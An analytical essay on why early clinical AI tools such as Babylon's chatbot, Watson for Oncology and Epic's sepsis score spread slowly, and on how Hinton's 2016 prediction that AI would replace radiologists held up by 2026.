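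Babylon also published a comparison of its chatbot with seven doctors on 100 invented cases (Razzaki and colleagues, 2018). The chatbot listed the right condition among its possible diagnoses 80% of the time, and the doctors averaged 84%. Razzaki and colleagues called the results comparable and judged the chatbot's advice on where to seek care to be safer on average. Fraser, Coiera and Wong replied in *The Lancet* later that year that the study offered no convincing evidence that the chatbot could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the chatbot might do significantly worse. Doctors had entered the symptoms, but the app was meant for patients, who may omit important symptoms or describe them badly. Babylon's researchers had also used few cases and had not tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

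David Watkins, a British cancer doctor, had been posting examples online of what he considered dangerous advice from Babylon's chatbot. In 2020 Babylon called him a "troll" and said that his roughly 2,400 tests had found 20 genuine errors. Later that year, the British medical devices regulator told him in a letter that his concerns were valid and that it shared them.

Babylon's NHS service, GP at Hand, opened in London in November 2017 and eventually registered more than 100,000 patients, most of them young adults. This was fast growth for a family practice, but patients joined mainly for quick video appointments with doctors, so registrations are a poor measure of how many people relied on the chatbot.

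Babylon's revenue exceeded the forecasts it gave investors. When it announced a stock-market listing in June 2021, at a valuation of $4.2 billion, it predicted revenue of about $321 million for that year and $710 million for 2022. Actual revenue was about $323 million in 2021 and $1.1 billion in 2022. Most of it came from American insurers, which paid Babylon a fixed sum per member to take on the cost of that member's care. Signing up more members raised revenue at once, but it also made Babylon responsible for more medical bills, and the company lost about $221 million in 2022. In August 2023 its American business filed for bankruptcy and its British business went into administration. Another company, eMed, bought the British operation, and GP at Hand stayed open.

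### What outsiders could have known

Much of the evidence against Watson was public early. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, from about 2015, described the system as struggling in health care. The MD Anderson audit from February 2017 was also public. Machine-learning experts told BioWorld that the real value in cancer lay in analysing radiology images, which Watson for Oncology didn't do. STAT's first investigation noted that no independent study had tested whether the product worked. IBM had heard similar complaints from its own customers, but outsiders didn't learn this until July 2018.

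Many observers nevertheless treated announcements as progress. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* contrasted the failed project with five announcements that IBM made in one morning. One was an agreement to connect more than 2,000 care providers in New York state, with the aim of cutting avoidable emergency visits and readmissions by a quarter. Another was a plan for doctors serving 675,000 patients in Massachusetts to use Watson. Both described what customers intended to do. IBM's annual report listed Jupiter among the sites where Watson was already informing treatment, although Jupiter had signed its agreement only in February 2017 and was due to start using the system in March.

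MIT Technology Review was more critical, writing in June 2017 that IBM had overhyped Watson. But it still ranked IBM 39th among the world's 50 smartest companies and thought Watson Health would probably lead the field because its partnerships would give it access to patient data. Stephen Kraus, an investor it interviewed, was more accurate, saying of the promised benefits that "it might not be happening in five years". IBM agreed to sell the business four and a half years later.

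It is harder to show that the professional forecasters relied on these announcements. IDC used the word "cognitive", as IBM did to sell Watson, but that alone doesn't establish where IDC got its forecast for cancer care. BIS Research did cite Babylon in October 2017, a month before GP at Hand opened, when it called personal health assistants the most used application of medical AI.

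## Why the first clinical AI tools spread slowly

Product quality seems to only partly explain how fast the first clinical AI tools spread. Watson for Oncology and Babylon's chatbot were weak products, but a sepsis warning score spread quickly despite performing poorly, and an accurate eye-screening program struggled in ordinary clinics.

### Accuracy in a new hospital

Epic released its sepsis score in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the software uses a hospital patient's records to estimate the risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hospitals had good reason to want it, because early treatment saves lives and federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

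In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, a University of Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 stays in the university's own hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model raised alerts in only 843 of these, or a third. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays overall, so about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and staff would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or 7% of all the sepsis cases.

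Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

Part of the gap came from different definitions of success. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict what doctors already suspect. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after a doctor had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the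 two sides defined sepsis differently. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

The rest of the gap may come from differences between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used one definition of sepsis at four American health systems, and the original score's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Earlier outside tests had found AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from Epic's figures, or from another hospital's, how well the score would work on its own patients.

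Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. Wong and colleagues found it better than the first at all four health systems, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures were consistent with the study's. The table, calculated from the study's results, shows what would happen in 1,000 patient visits if each health system set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

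| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases caught | Visits with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 41 | 25 | About 190 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 64 | 38 | About 150 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 35 | 21 | About 80 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 18 | 11 | About 50 |

Even the better version raises four or more alerts for each case it catches. Hospitals also can't simply copy each other's settings, because the threshold that catches 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The figures exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan.

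Poor accuracy didn't stop hospitals from adopting the first version of Epic's score. Epic's software was in 56% of American hospitals and health systems by 2021, so most of the work of connecting the score to patients' records had been done. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the second version, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals between them were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. A smaller company without Epic's existing presence in hospitals had to persuade each one separately. A careful hospital would then want to test the product on its own patients, which takes time and staff.

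### An accurate program in a busy clinic

Thailand was a good place to try automated eye screening because it had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's program could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics using a Google program. The program rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to refuse poor ones to avoid wrong answers, but the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected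 had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which the nurses thought was sometimes unnecessary. Images also had to be uploaded over slow connections, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. Tests on stored photographs would not have revealed these problems.

Google's researchers responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved patients some journeys, but it took up specialists' time, which the program was supposed to save.

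The system's accuracy seems to have been less of a problem. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The deep-learning system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. When the system worked well, nurses liked it. One had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and patients mostly didn't mind that a machine was reading their images.

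Clinics elsewhere had similar trouble. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of eye-screening AI in practice, reports several studies in which programs couldn't grade 3% to 24% of images. In another study, the AI rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. The AI also marked 41% of images for referral, compared with 24% for manual diagnosis. Extra referrals matter most where specialists are scarce, which is also where automated screening can help most. The review also describes an Australian trial in which a program trained on images from Chinese patients wrongly flagged healthy eyes more often in Aboriginal Australians than in other patients.

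### Covid-19 models

The pandemic gave hospitals an urgent reason to try new tools, and researchers built hundreds of AI tools in response. But the Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, concluded that AI had made little or no difference to the fight against covid (reported in MIT Technology Review, 2021).

In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed models that diagnose the disease or predict how ill a patient will become, and updated the review as new models appeared. The first update covered papers up to April 2020. They found 66 models and recommended none. By July 2020 there were 232, and they thought two were promising. In the final version, they assessed 606 studies of prognostic models, counting each new model and each later test of a model separately, and judged only 29 (5%) to be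 at low risk of bias.

The most common fault was too few patients, which affected 67% of the studies. Some researchers also left out patients who had neither died nor recovered when the study ended, which distorts the apparent death rate. Even in studies at low risk of bias, models did worse on new patients. The C index, which is roughly equivalent to the AUC, was 0.77 to 0.93 in studies that developed a model and 0.56 to 0.78 in studies that tested an existing one on other data.

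Programs that read chest scans fared no better. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, screened 2,212 papers, examined 61 in detail, and concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Some researchers used children as the comparison group for adults with covid, so a program could have scored well by telling children from adults. Many used public collections to which anyone could contribute images, so no one could confirm that the patients had covid. In 47 of the 61 papers, researchers tested their program only on data from the same source as the training data. One team's supposedly independent test data included the images used to train its program.

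These reviews are an imperfect guide to medical AI in general. Roberts and colleagues excluded most of the relevant papers for poor documentation or low quality scores, but a badly described program may still work. Many of the models that Wynants and colleagues reviewed were ordinary statistical scores, and a few predicted reasonably well. The need for diagnostic models also shrank quickly once laboratory tests became widely available after the summer of 2020. But reliable evidence was lacking, and hospitals were probably right not to use most of these models, even in an emergency.

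### Who pays

Hospitals have to pay for most AI tools from their general budgets, in the hope of saving staff time or treating more patients. Some tools, such as Epic's predictive algorithms, come bundled with something else. For the rest, *Scaling Adoption of Medical AI* (Abramoff, Dai and Zou, 2024) describes two main ways to earn money in the United States. Abramoff has an interest in the subject because he is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which sells software that screens for retinopathy.

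One way to make money from a clinical AI tool is to charge for each use. This takes a permanent billing code and a price set by Medicare, and private insurers often follow Medicare's lead. Getting the code and price is slow and expensive for a small company. Medicare also makes temporary extra payments for new technology, but these expire. Abramoff and colleagues point out that claims for AI retinopathy screening began to climb immediately after Medicare started paying for it nationwide. This is only one product, but the timing is hard to explain without the payment.

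The second is to help a clinic earn a bonus for good care. One of Medicare's quality measures requires at least 80% of a clinic's patients with diabetes to have a yearly eye examination. A clinic with 1,000 such patients, 400 of whom already have the examination, would need to examine 400 more. If AI screening reaches only 300 of them, the clinic typically earns no bonus. The bonus is therefore a strong reason to buy the software if a clinic expects to reach 80%, but almost no reason otherwise.

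The bonus can be worth more than the fee for clinics that do reach the target. One Californian clinic told Abramoff that the bonus could be up to ten times higher per patient. Some clinics therefore use the software without billing for it, which is another reason insurance claims undercount AI use.

A company can have a good product and still fail because too few customers' insurers cover it. Abramoff and colleagues give the example of Pear Therapeutics, which made software for treating patients. It had several regulatory authorisations, distribution partners and evidence of better outcomes, but it went bankrupt in 2023 because too few insurers would pay. A billing code doesn't guarantee payment either. Medicare refused to pay for about two thirds of the AI services that radiologists billed in 2023.

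### Liability and trust

If a program makes a mistake, it may be unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer is responsible. The consultancy EY argues that few organisations will risk adopting AI quickly while the rules on safety and liability are unclear. This is plausible but hard to test, because hospitals that decide against a product rarely publish their reasons.

Billing data suggest that liability wasn't the main obstacle. With most diagnostic tools, a doctor sees the output and makes the decision, so the tool presumably changes little about who is responsible. The retinopathy programs that Medicare pays for decide by themselves whether to refer a patient. If fear of liability had been the main obstacle, these programs should have been among the last to spread, but they were the second most billed of the 16 AI procedures found in insurance claims up to 2023. They may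 be an exception, since a wrong referral decision in a yearly screening is less immediately dangerous than a missed stroke.

Warning systems may carry a different legal risk, because a hospital that uses a sepsis score presumably has a record of every alert, including those its staff dismissed. At Michigan, 88% of the patients flagged by the first version did not have sepsis, so staff would have had good reason to dismiss most alerts, and some of the dismissed alerts would have been correct.

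Trust was also a practical problem. Nurses in Thailand became frustrated when an AI program rejected scans that looked healthy to them, and doctors who receive many false alarms tend to stop paying attention to the alerts. Abramoff, a longtime advocate of medical AI, warned in 2020 that bad experiences could cause a backlash.

### Economists' explanations

Brookings' *Why is AI adoption in health care lagging*, by the economists Goldfarb and Teodoridis, measures the lag with job advertisements from more than 40,000 online job boards and company websites. From 2015 to 2018, only 1 in 1,850 jobs in health care and social assistance required AI skills, compared with more than 1 in 100 in the information industry. Only construction had a lower share. In an earlier study with the same data, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2020, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*) found that under 3% of hospitals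 had advertised any job requiring AI skills.

Job advertisements are better evidence of building AI than of using it. A hospital doesn't need to hire a machine-learning engineer to switch on Epic's sepsis score, and a radiology department can buy finished software. *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals* (Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis, 2025) reports different adoption rates depending on the measure: 27% of hospitals according to a survey about AI use in operations, 14% according to whether they employed people with AI skills, and 8% according to their researchers' publications. Health care was probably behind other industries, but the advertisements exaggerate the gap.

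The Brookings report gives four explanations, which Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons why AI adoption in healthcare is lagging* summarises as the limits of algorithms, poor access to data, regulation and misaligned incentives. The sepsis and covid models are evidence for the first two, and payment rules are evidence for the last. Regulation is a less convincing explanation, at least for medical devices in the United States, where FDA authorisations grew by 38% a year while sales of imaging software fell far behind the forecasts.

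Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis also found that hospitals with an integrated salary model were more likely to adopt AI. This fits the explanation based on incentives, because a hospital that pays a doctor's salary can benefit directly when software saves the doctor time, whereas a hospital that buys software for independent doctors may gain nothing. But so few hospitals had adopted AI that the economists warn against reading much into the statistics.

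American hospitals adopted electronic health records after public subsidy, which makes records a useful comparison for AI. Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis found that adoption of AI, like that of electronic records, was higher in larger hospitals and metropolitan areas. But the government subsidised records as a whole category, while payment for AI came through individual billing codes, which most tools never received. Hospital management could also buy a records system in a single large purchase, whereas each AI tool needed its own budget, users and connection to existing systems. Anyone who expected AI to spread as quickly as records had would have needed to explain who would subsidise it.

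### What was foreseeable in 2016

The payment problem was visible at the time, since the first of the billing codes that researchers later used to track AI dates from 2018. The risk of relying on early accuracy studies was also visible, since mammography software had been on sale since 1998 and its early results had looked much better than its later ones. Singh calls the weakness of billing codes for identifying sepsis "well recognized". The economists Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis note in their draft, *Machine Learning in Healthcare*, that computer scientists and doctors had seen medical AI's potential since the 1970s.

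The clearest warnings came slightly later. In February 2017 the auditors of MD Anderson's Watson project described a system that nobody had updated to work with the hospital's new records software. Signify Research's 2018 forecast for imaging software named most of the barriers but assumed that they would soon fall. Other problems were much harder to predict. Nobody could have known what share of photographs Google's program would reject until someone tried it in a Thai clinic.

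### What had eased by 2026

Integration has improved most for hospitals that buy AI from their records-system vendor, as most hospitals with predictive AI do. Independent developers benefit little from this and now have to compete with software that is already installed. Some products have become more accurate in new settings. Epic's second sepsis score is a clear example, although many hospitals have not switched to it.

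Getting insurers to pay has become easier for a few tools, and Heartflow's case numbers show how quickly a product can grow once they do. But most authorised devices still have no billing code of their own. Evidence has improved least, and at the end of 2025 very few registered trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients.

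## The prediction that AI would replace radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known prediction about AI in medicine at a machine-learning conference in Toronto in November 2016. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* article, quotes him saying that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious" AI would outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, and added that there were already plenty of radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

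Hinton's five-year period ended in 2021 and his ten-year period in November 2026. Unlike many forecasters, he gave both a date and a profession, but he didn't specify which images he meant or how anyone would decide whether AI was doing better.

### What others said at the time

Two months earlier, the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel had made a similar prediction in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists, who examine tissue samples. Both groups mostly interpret digitised images, which a hospital can feed straight into an algorithm. Obermeyer and Emanuel thought algorithms could already replace the second radiologist who reads a mammogram. They expected machines to exceed human accuracy soon, but did not name a year.

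Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, told *The Economist* in 2016 that a radiologist might be more likely to be replaced than the radiologist's executive assistant, because the assistant does many different tasks. Ng recognized that a job with many tasks is hard to automate, but assumed that a radiologist's job consists of a single task.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in Toronto, recalls that Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, were on stage with Hinton and did not object. Gans found the argument compelling himself. He and two colleagues looked into what radiologists do for their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) and concluded that people would keep five roles, at least in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling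 the machine when they had information it lacked.

Doctors who disagreed with Hinton mostly expected the job to change. In December 2016 Saurabh Jha, a radiologist, and Eric Topol argued in the journal *JAMA* that radiologists and pathologists should become "information specialists" who manage what AI extracts from images, and that the two specialties might merge. In 2019 Langlotz answered that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't.

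### The steps in the argument

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists doesn't follow from his prediction alone. It needs roughly these four claims:

1. AI will read medical images better than radiologists by the date given.
2. Reading images is the job.
3. Once a machine reads better than a radiologist, it will replace the radiologist.
4. Demand for scans is fixed, so faster reading means fewer radiologists.

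Hinton argued for the first claim and left the other three unstated.

### Whether AI reads images better

By 2021, AI read images better than radiologists only on narrow tasks. Gans quotes an essay by Deena Mousa, who explains that most radiology models detect a single finding in a single type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest CT. To cover even a modest part of a day's work with AI, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models.

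General AI systems, which accept any image and answer in words, avoid this problem, and researchers have tested them on hard cases since 2025. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone. The doctors and AI systems had to name the most specific diagnosis and got half a mark for a partly correct answer. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. The best of five AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, and the worst, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 1%.

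Progress after that was fast. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested a new Google model on the same cases in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. It scored 51% in one run through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. The claim that it surpassed trainees is less certain, because the original paper's figures for trainees are inconsistent. Its breakdown by type of scan gives them 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which averages about 56% over the 50 cases. If that is their true score, the new model only matched them.

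The same laboratory later built a larger test that also measures whether a reader knows when not to give a diagnosis. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes this second version, which tested 16 models on 200 cases. Readers rate their confidence in each diagnosis and can also answer "I don't know", which scores zero. With full confidence, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 10, so the maximum score is 2,000. A reader who answers every case with full confidence and gets 70% right scores 140 × 10 − 60 × 10 = 800, while one who answers only 60% of the cases, all correctly and with full confidence, scores 1,200.

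The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases, according to the research team. Hospitals would care whether software declines a case or gets it wrong, because a radiologist can take over a declined case but may not notice a confident mistake.

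Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading general models 32 real patient cases with imaging, and experts graded the answers against each patient's documented clinical course. The researchers observed that the models tend to stop reading an image at the first finding, which is dangerous when a patient has two things wrong. But they had picked cases with a feature known to mislead readers who rely on familiar patterns, so the results can't be extended to an ordinary day's scans.

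*ABRA* (2026) measures separately how well AI agents operate a radiologist's image-viewing software and how well they read the images. The agents scored 69% to 100% at marking abnormalities on the scan when they received the correct findings in advance, but 0% to 25% when they had to find the abnormalities themselves.

Models built specifically for radiology have done better against doctors. A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), describes DAMO RADAR, a model that Alibaba's research institute and a hospital in Hangzhou published in *Science* in September 2026. It was trained on abdominal CT scans paired with doctors' reports, and it checks for 146 conditions in 18 organs at once. Its average AUC on nearly 40,000 real examinations was 0.913. In a comparison on 300 patients, it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, and the three who beat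 it were all senior.

Of these results, this one is the closest to what Hinton described, and it came two months before his ten-year limit. It is also evidence against one of Gans's objections, that AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without being told what to look for. But the radiologists worked without the patients' symptoms, medical history or blood tests, which they would normally use, and abdominal CT is only one kind of scan. *Harrison.Rad 1.5*, another radiology model, covers more kinds of image. According to its developer's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), it was the only system tested to reach the pass standard in a simulated version of an exam British radiologists take to qualify.

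Hinton's five-year forecast was therefore wrong, and his ten-year forecast was partly right. By late 2026, AI could match or beat most radiologists on some large, well-defined reading tasks, but not across the whole range of images. The best general models were still less reliable than radiologists on the hardest cases.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Most of these tests, like the early studies of retinal software, used stored images. The strongest evidence from real patients comes from the MASAI trial, run within Sweden's national breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

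The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, a commercial AI program first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

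The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They matter because the screening missed some of them.

| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

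The trial was designed to show that AI support was not appreciably worse, and its designers had set an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher as acceptable. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so even the upper end was within that limit. AusDoc's headline that AI cuts interval cancers by 12% overstates the result. The confidence interval includes 1, and the difference of about 11 cases between groups of 53,000 women each could easily be due to chance. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031).

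Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports earlier results from the trial, in which screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%. The ASCO Post adds that false positives did not increase.

The 44% reduction comes almost entirely from the rule for how many radiologists read each mammogram. When two radiologists read every mammogram, there are 2 readings per woman. If the program sent a tenth of mammograms to two readers and the rest to one, there would be 1.1, which is 45% fewer. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the trial doesn't show that radiologists read faster with AI. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so there would usually be no second reading to eliminate.

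Obermeyer and Emanuel wrote in 2016 that algorithms could already replace the second reader of mammograms. The Swedish trial supports this for the great majority of women, although the full evidence arrived almost ten years later. Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, saw the result as a way to relieve pressure on radiologists. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that AI could let them focus on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times.

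### How much of the job is reading

Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to Mousa's essay. They spend the rest overseeing examinations, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and checking which scans other doctors have ordered. Some also carry out procedures, such as guiding a needle or catheter with live images.

The estimate comes from a 2012 study of radiologists at three hospitals, which found that they spent 36% of their time directly interpreting images. The share is probably higher for many other radiologists. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies per night shift, which can't have left much time for anything else. The same is presumably true of radiologists who work remotely for reporting companies. The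 claim that the job consists of reading scans is therefore wrong for a hospital radiologist who teaches and does procedures, but close to right for one who reads scans overnight.

The other tasks are also less separate from reading than the time study suggests. A radiologist can advise a surgeon about a scan because the radiologist has read it. If software did all the reading, surgeons might consult the software instead for some questions and still need a person who understands images for others. The two-thirds of time spent on other work is therefore an upper limit on what would be left if AI took over reading completely.

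### Whether a better reader replaces the radiologist

Software that reads scans better than a radiologist doesn't automatically replace the radiologist, partly because of insurance rules. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for an imaging study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A hospital that let AI report scans alone would lose that income however accurate the AI was. The rule could change, and Medicare already pays for retinopathy software that refers patients without a doctor's judgement. But while it stands, AI will save radiologists time only if checking its reading is faster than reading the scan themselves.

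Langlotz, who directs a centre for AI in medical imaging at Stanford University, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to follow up every detection and work out which are false. In the study of DAMO RADAR, however, radiologists took 30.7% less time per case with the AI's prompts, and their sensitivity rose by about 10%. Both can be true, because one program that covers 146 conditions produces a single set of prompts, while dozens of separate tools each produce their own false alarms. The time saving was measured in a reader study, and a busy department may not match it.

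Liability is a further obstacle. According to Mousa, insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a software fault could harm many patients at once, whereas one doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. The problem seems more serious for a program that reports on its own than for one that assists a radiologist, who still signs the report.

### Demand for scans

American radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the increase partly to an ageing population and wider health insurance, and partly to AI tools that have made scans cheaper and quicker to produce. If that is right, AI has given radiologists more scans to read while also offering help with reading them.

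Radiology had been through something similar when hospitals replaced film with digital images. According to Mousa's essay, each radiologist could then read many more scans, but no jobs were lost because the number of imaging procedures per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Cheaper reading and better scanners both contributed to that rise, but the episode shows that demand can grow faster than productivity even when productivity rises a lot.

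As a rough calculation, suppose AI saved every radiologist 30.7% of reading time, as in the DAMO RADAR study, and reading took a third of the working day. Working time per scan would fall by about 10%, and about 11% more scans would use up the saving. At the growth rate from 2018 to early 2025, that increase would take between three and four years. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, the number of scans would have to rise by 50%, which would take more than a decade. Faster reading alone is therefore unlikely to reduce the number of radiologists, but software that took over reading completely could do so if it spread quickly.

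### Jobs and pay

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in the decade after Hinton's prediction, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400. Mayo is one of the most enthusiastic users of medical AI, so its hiring is good evidence that a hospital can adopt AI and employ more radiologists. One of its radiologists saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a tool she helped develop. But Mayo may have grown faster than the country as a whole partly by hiring people from other hospitals.

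Recruiters were struggling to fill radiologist jobs in 2026. In May, the recruitment platform RadBoard counted 7,469 active job postings, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024.

Estimates of radiologists' average pay in 2025 range from $520,000, in Mousa's essay, to $571,000, in a survey by the medical website Medscape. The lower figure was 48% above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by about 36% in that time, so the real increase was about 9%. That is a modest rise for a profession in short supply, but pay would presumably have fallen if hospitals had expected to need fewer radiologists. Medscape found a 9% rise in a single year.

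The American College of Radiology's research institute projected in 2025 that the supply of radiologists would grow by about 26% over 30 years, even if the number of training places stayed the same. That is about 0.8% a year, slightly slower than the past decade's growth. The projection doesn't show whether AI will replace radiologists, because it extrapolates from training places and retirements, and a large change in how radiologists work would alter both.

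Britain has a shortage too. The Royal College of Radiologists' census for 2024 put the shortfall of consultant radiologists at 29% and forecast that it would reach 39% by 2029. The college represents radiologists and campaigns for more training places, and its figure depends on a judgment of how many radiologists the health service needs. Even so, a shortfall this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that there were plenty of radiologists in 2016.

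Staff who operate the scanners are also scarce. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimates that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, some 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size. Jones helps run a training programme for technologists and so has an interest in the shortage, but the figures come from a labour-market data firm. Jones also warns that AI may take over the routine work that beginners used to learn on, which could reduce the number of new entrants without affecting existing staff.

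### Hinton's reply and the advice to stop training

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists working with AI to interpret most medical images within a few years, more efficiently and accurately than before.

His reply is a fair defence of the first claim, since AI's reading of scans has improved in the direction he predicted. But advice to stop training radiologists concerns the whole profession, and a prediction about image analysis alone doesn't justify it. The new forecast is also less risky than the old one because it expects radiologists to remain involved. Checking it would require the share of scans that radiologists read with AI, but the best British figure, 75% in 2025, is the share of departments that use any AI.

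Gans makes the same distinction between Hinton's prediction and his advice. The prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task was within Hinton's expertise. Whether to train fewer doctors also depends on payment, regulation and the rest of a radiologist's work, about which he had no special knowledge.

Gans treats radiologists as an early warning for other occupations and is reassured by the demand for them. That demand is reassuring only if AI had taken over much of the reading, and by Mousa's account it hadn't, because each tool covered so little. Radiologists' survival up to 2025 is therefore good evidence that narrow tools don't replace a profession, but weak evidence about whether a system that can read most scans would.

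Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have worsened the shortage of them. Radiology training in the United States lasts five or six years, so if no one had started after 2016, the country would have had no new radiologists from about 2022. By the end of 2026 it would have been missing four or five year groups of roughly a thousand each, in a market that already had more than 7,000 open postings. The shortage would also have been slow to correct, because trainees starting in 2026 would not qualify until the early 2030s. If Hinton had been right and training had continued, some radiologists would have had to change jobs in mid-career, which is bad for them but easier to correct.

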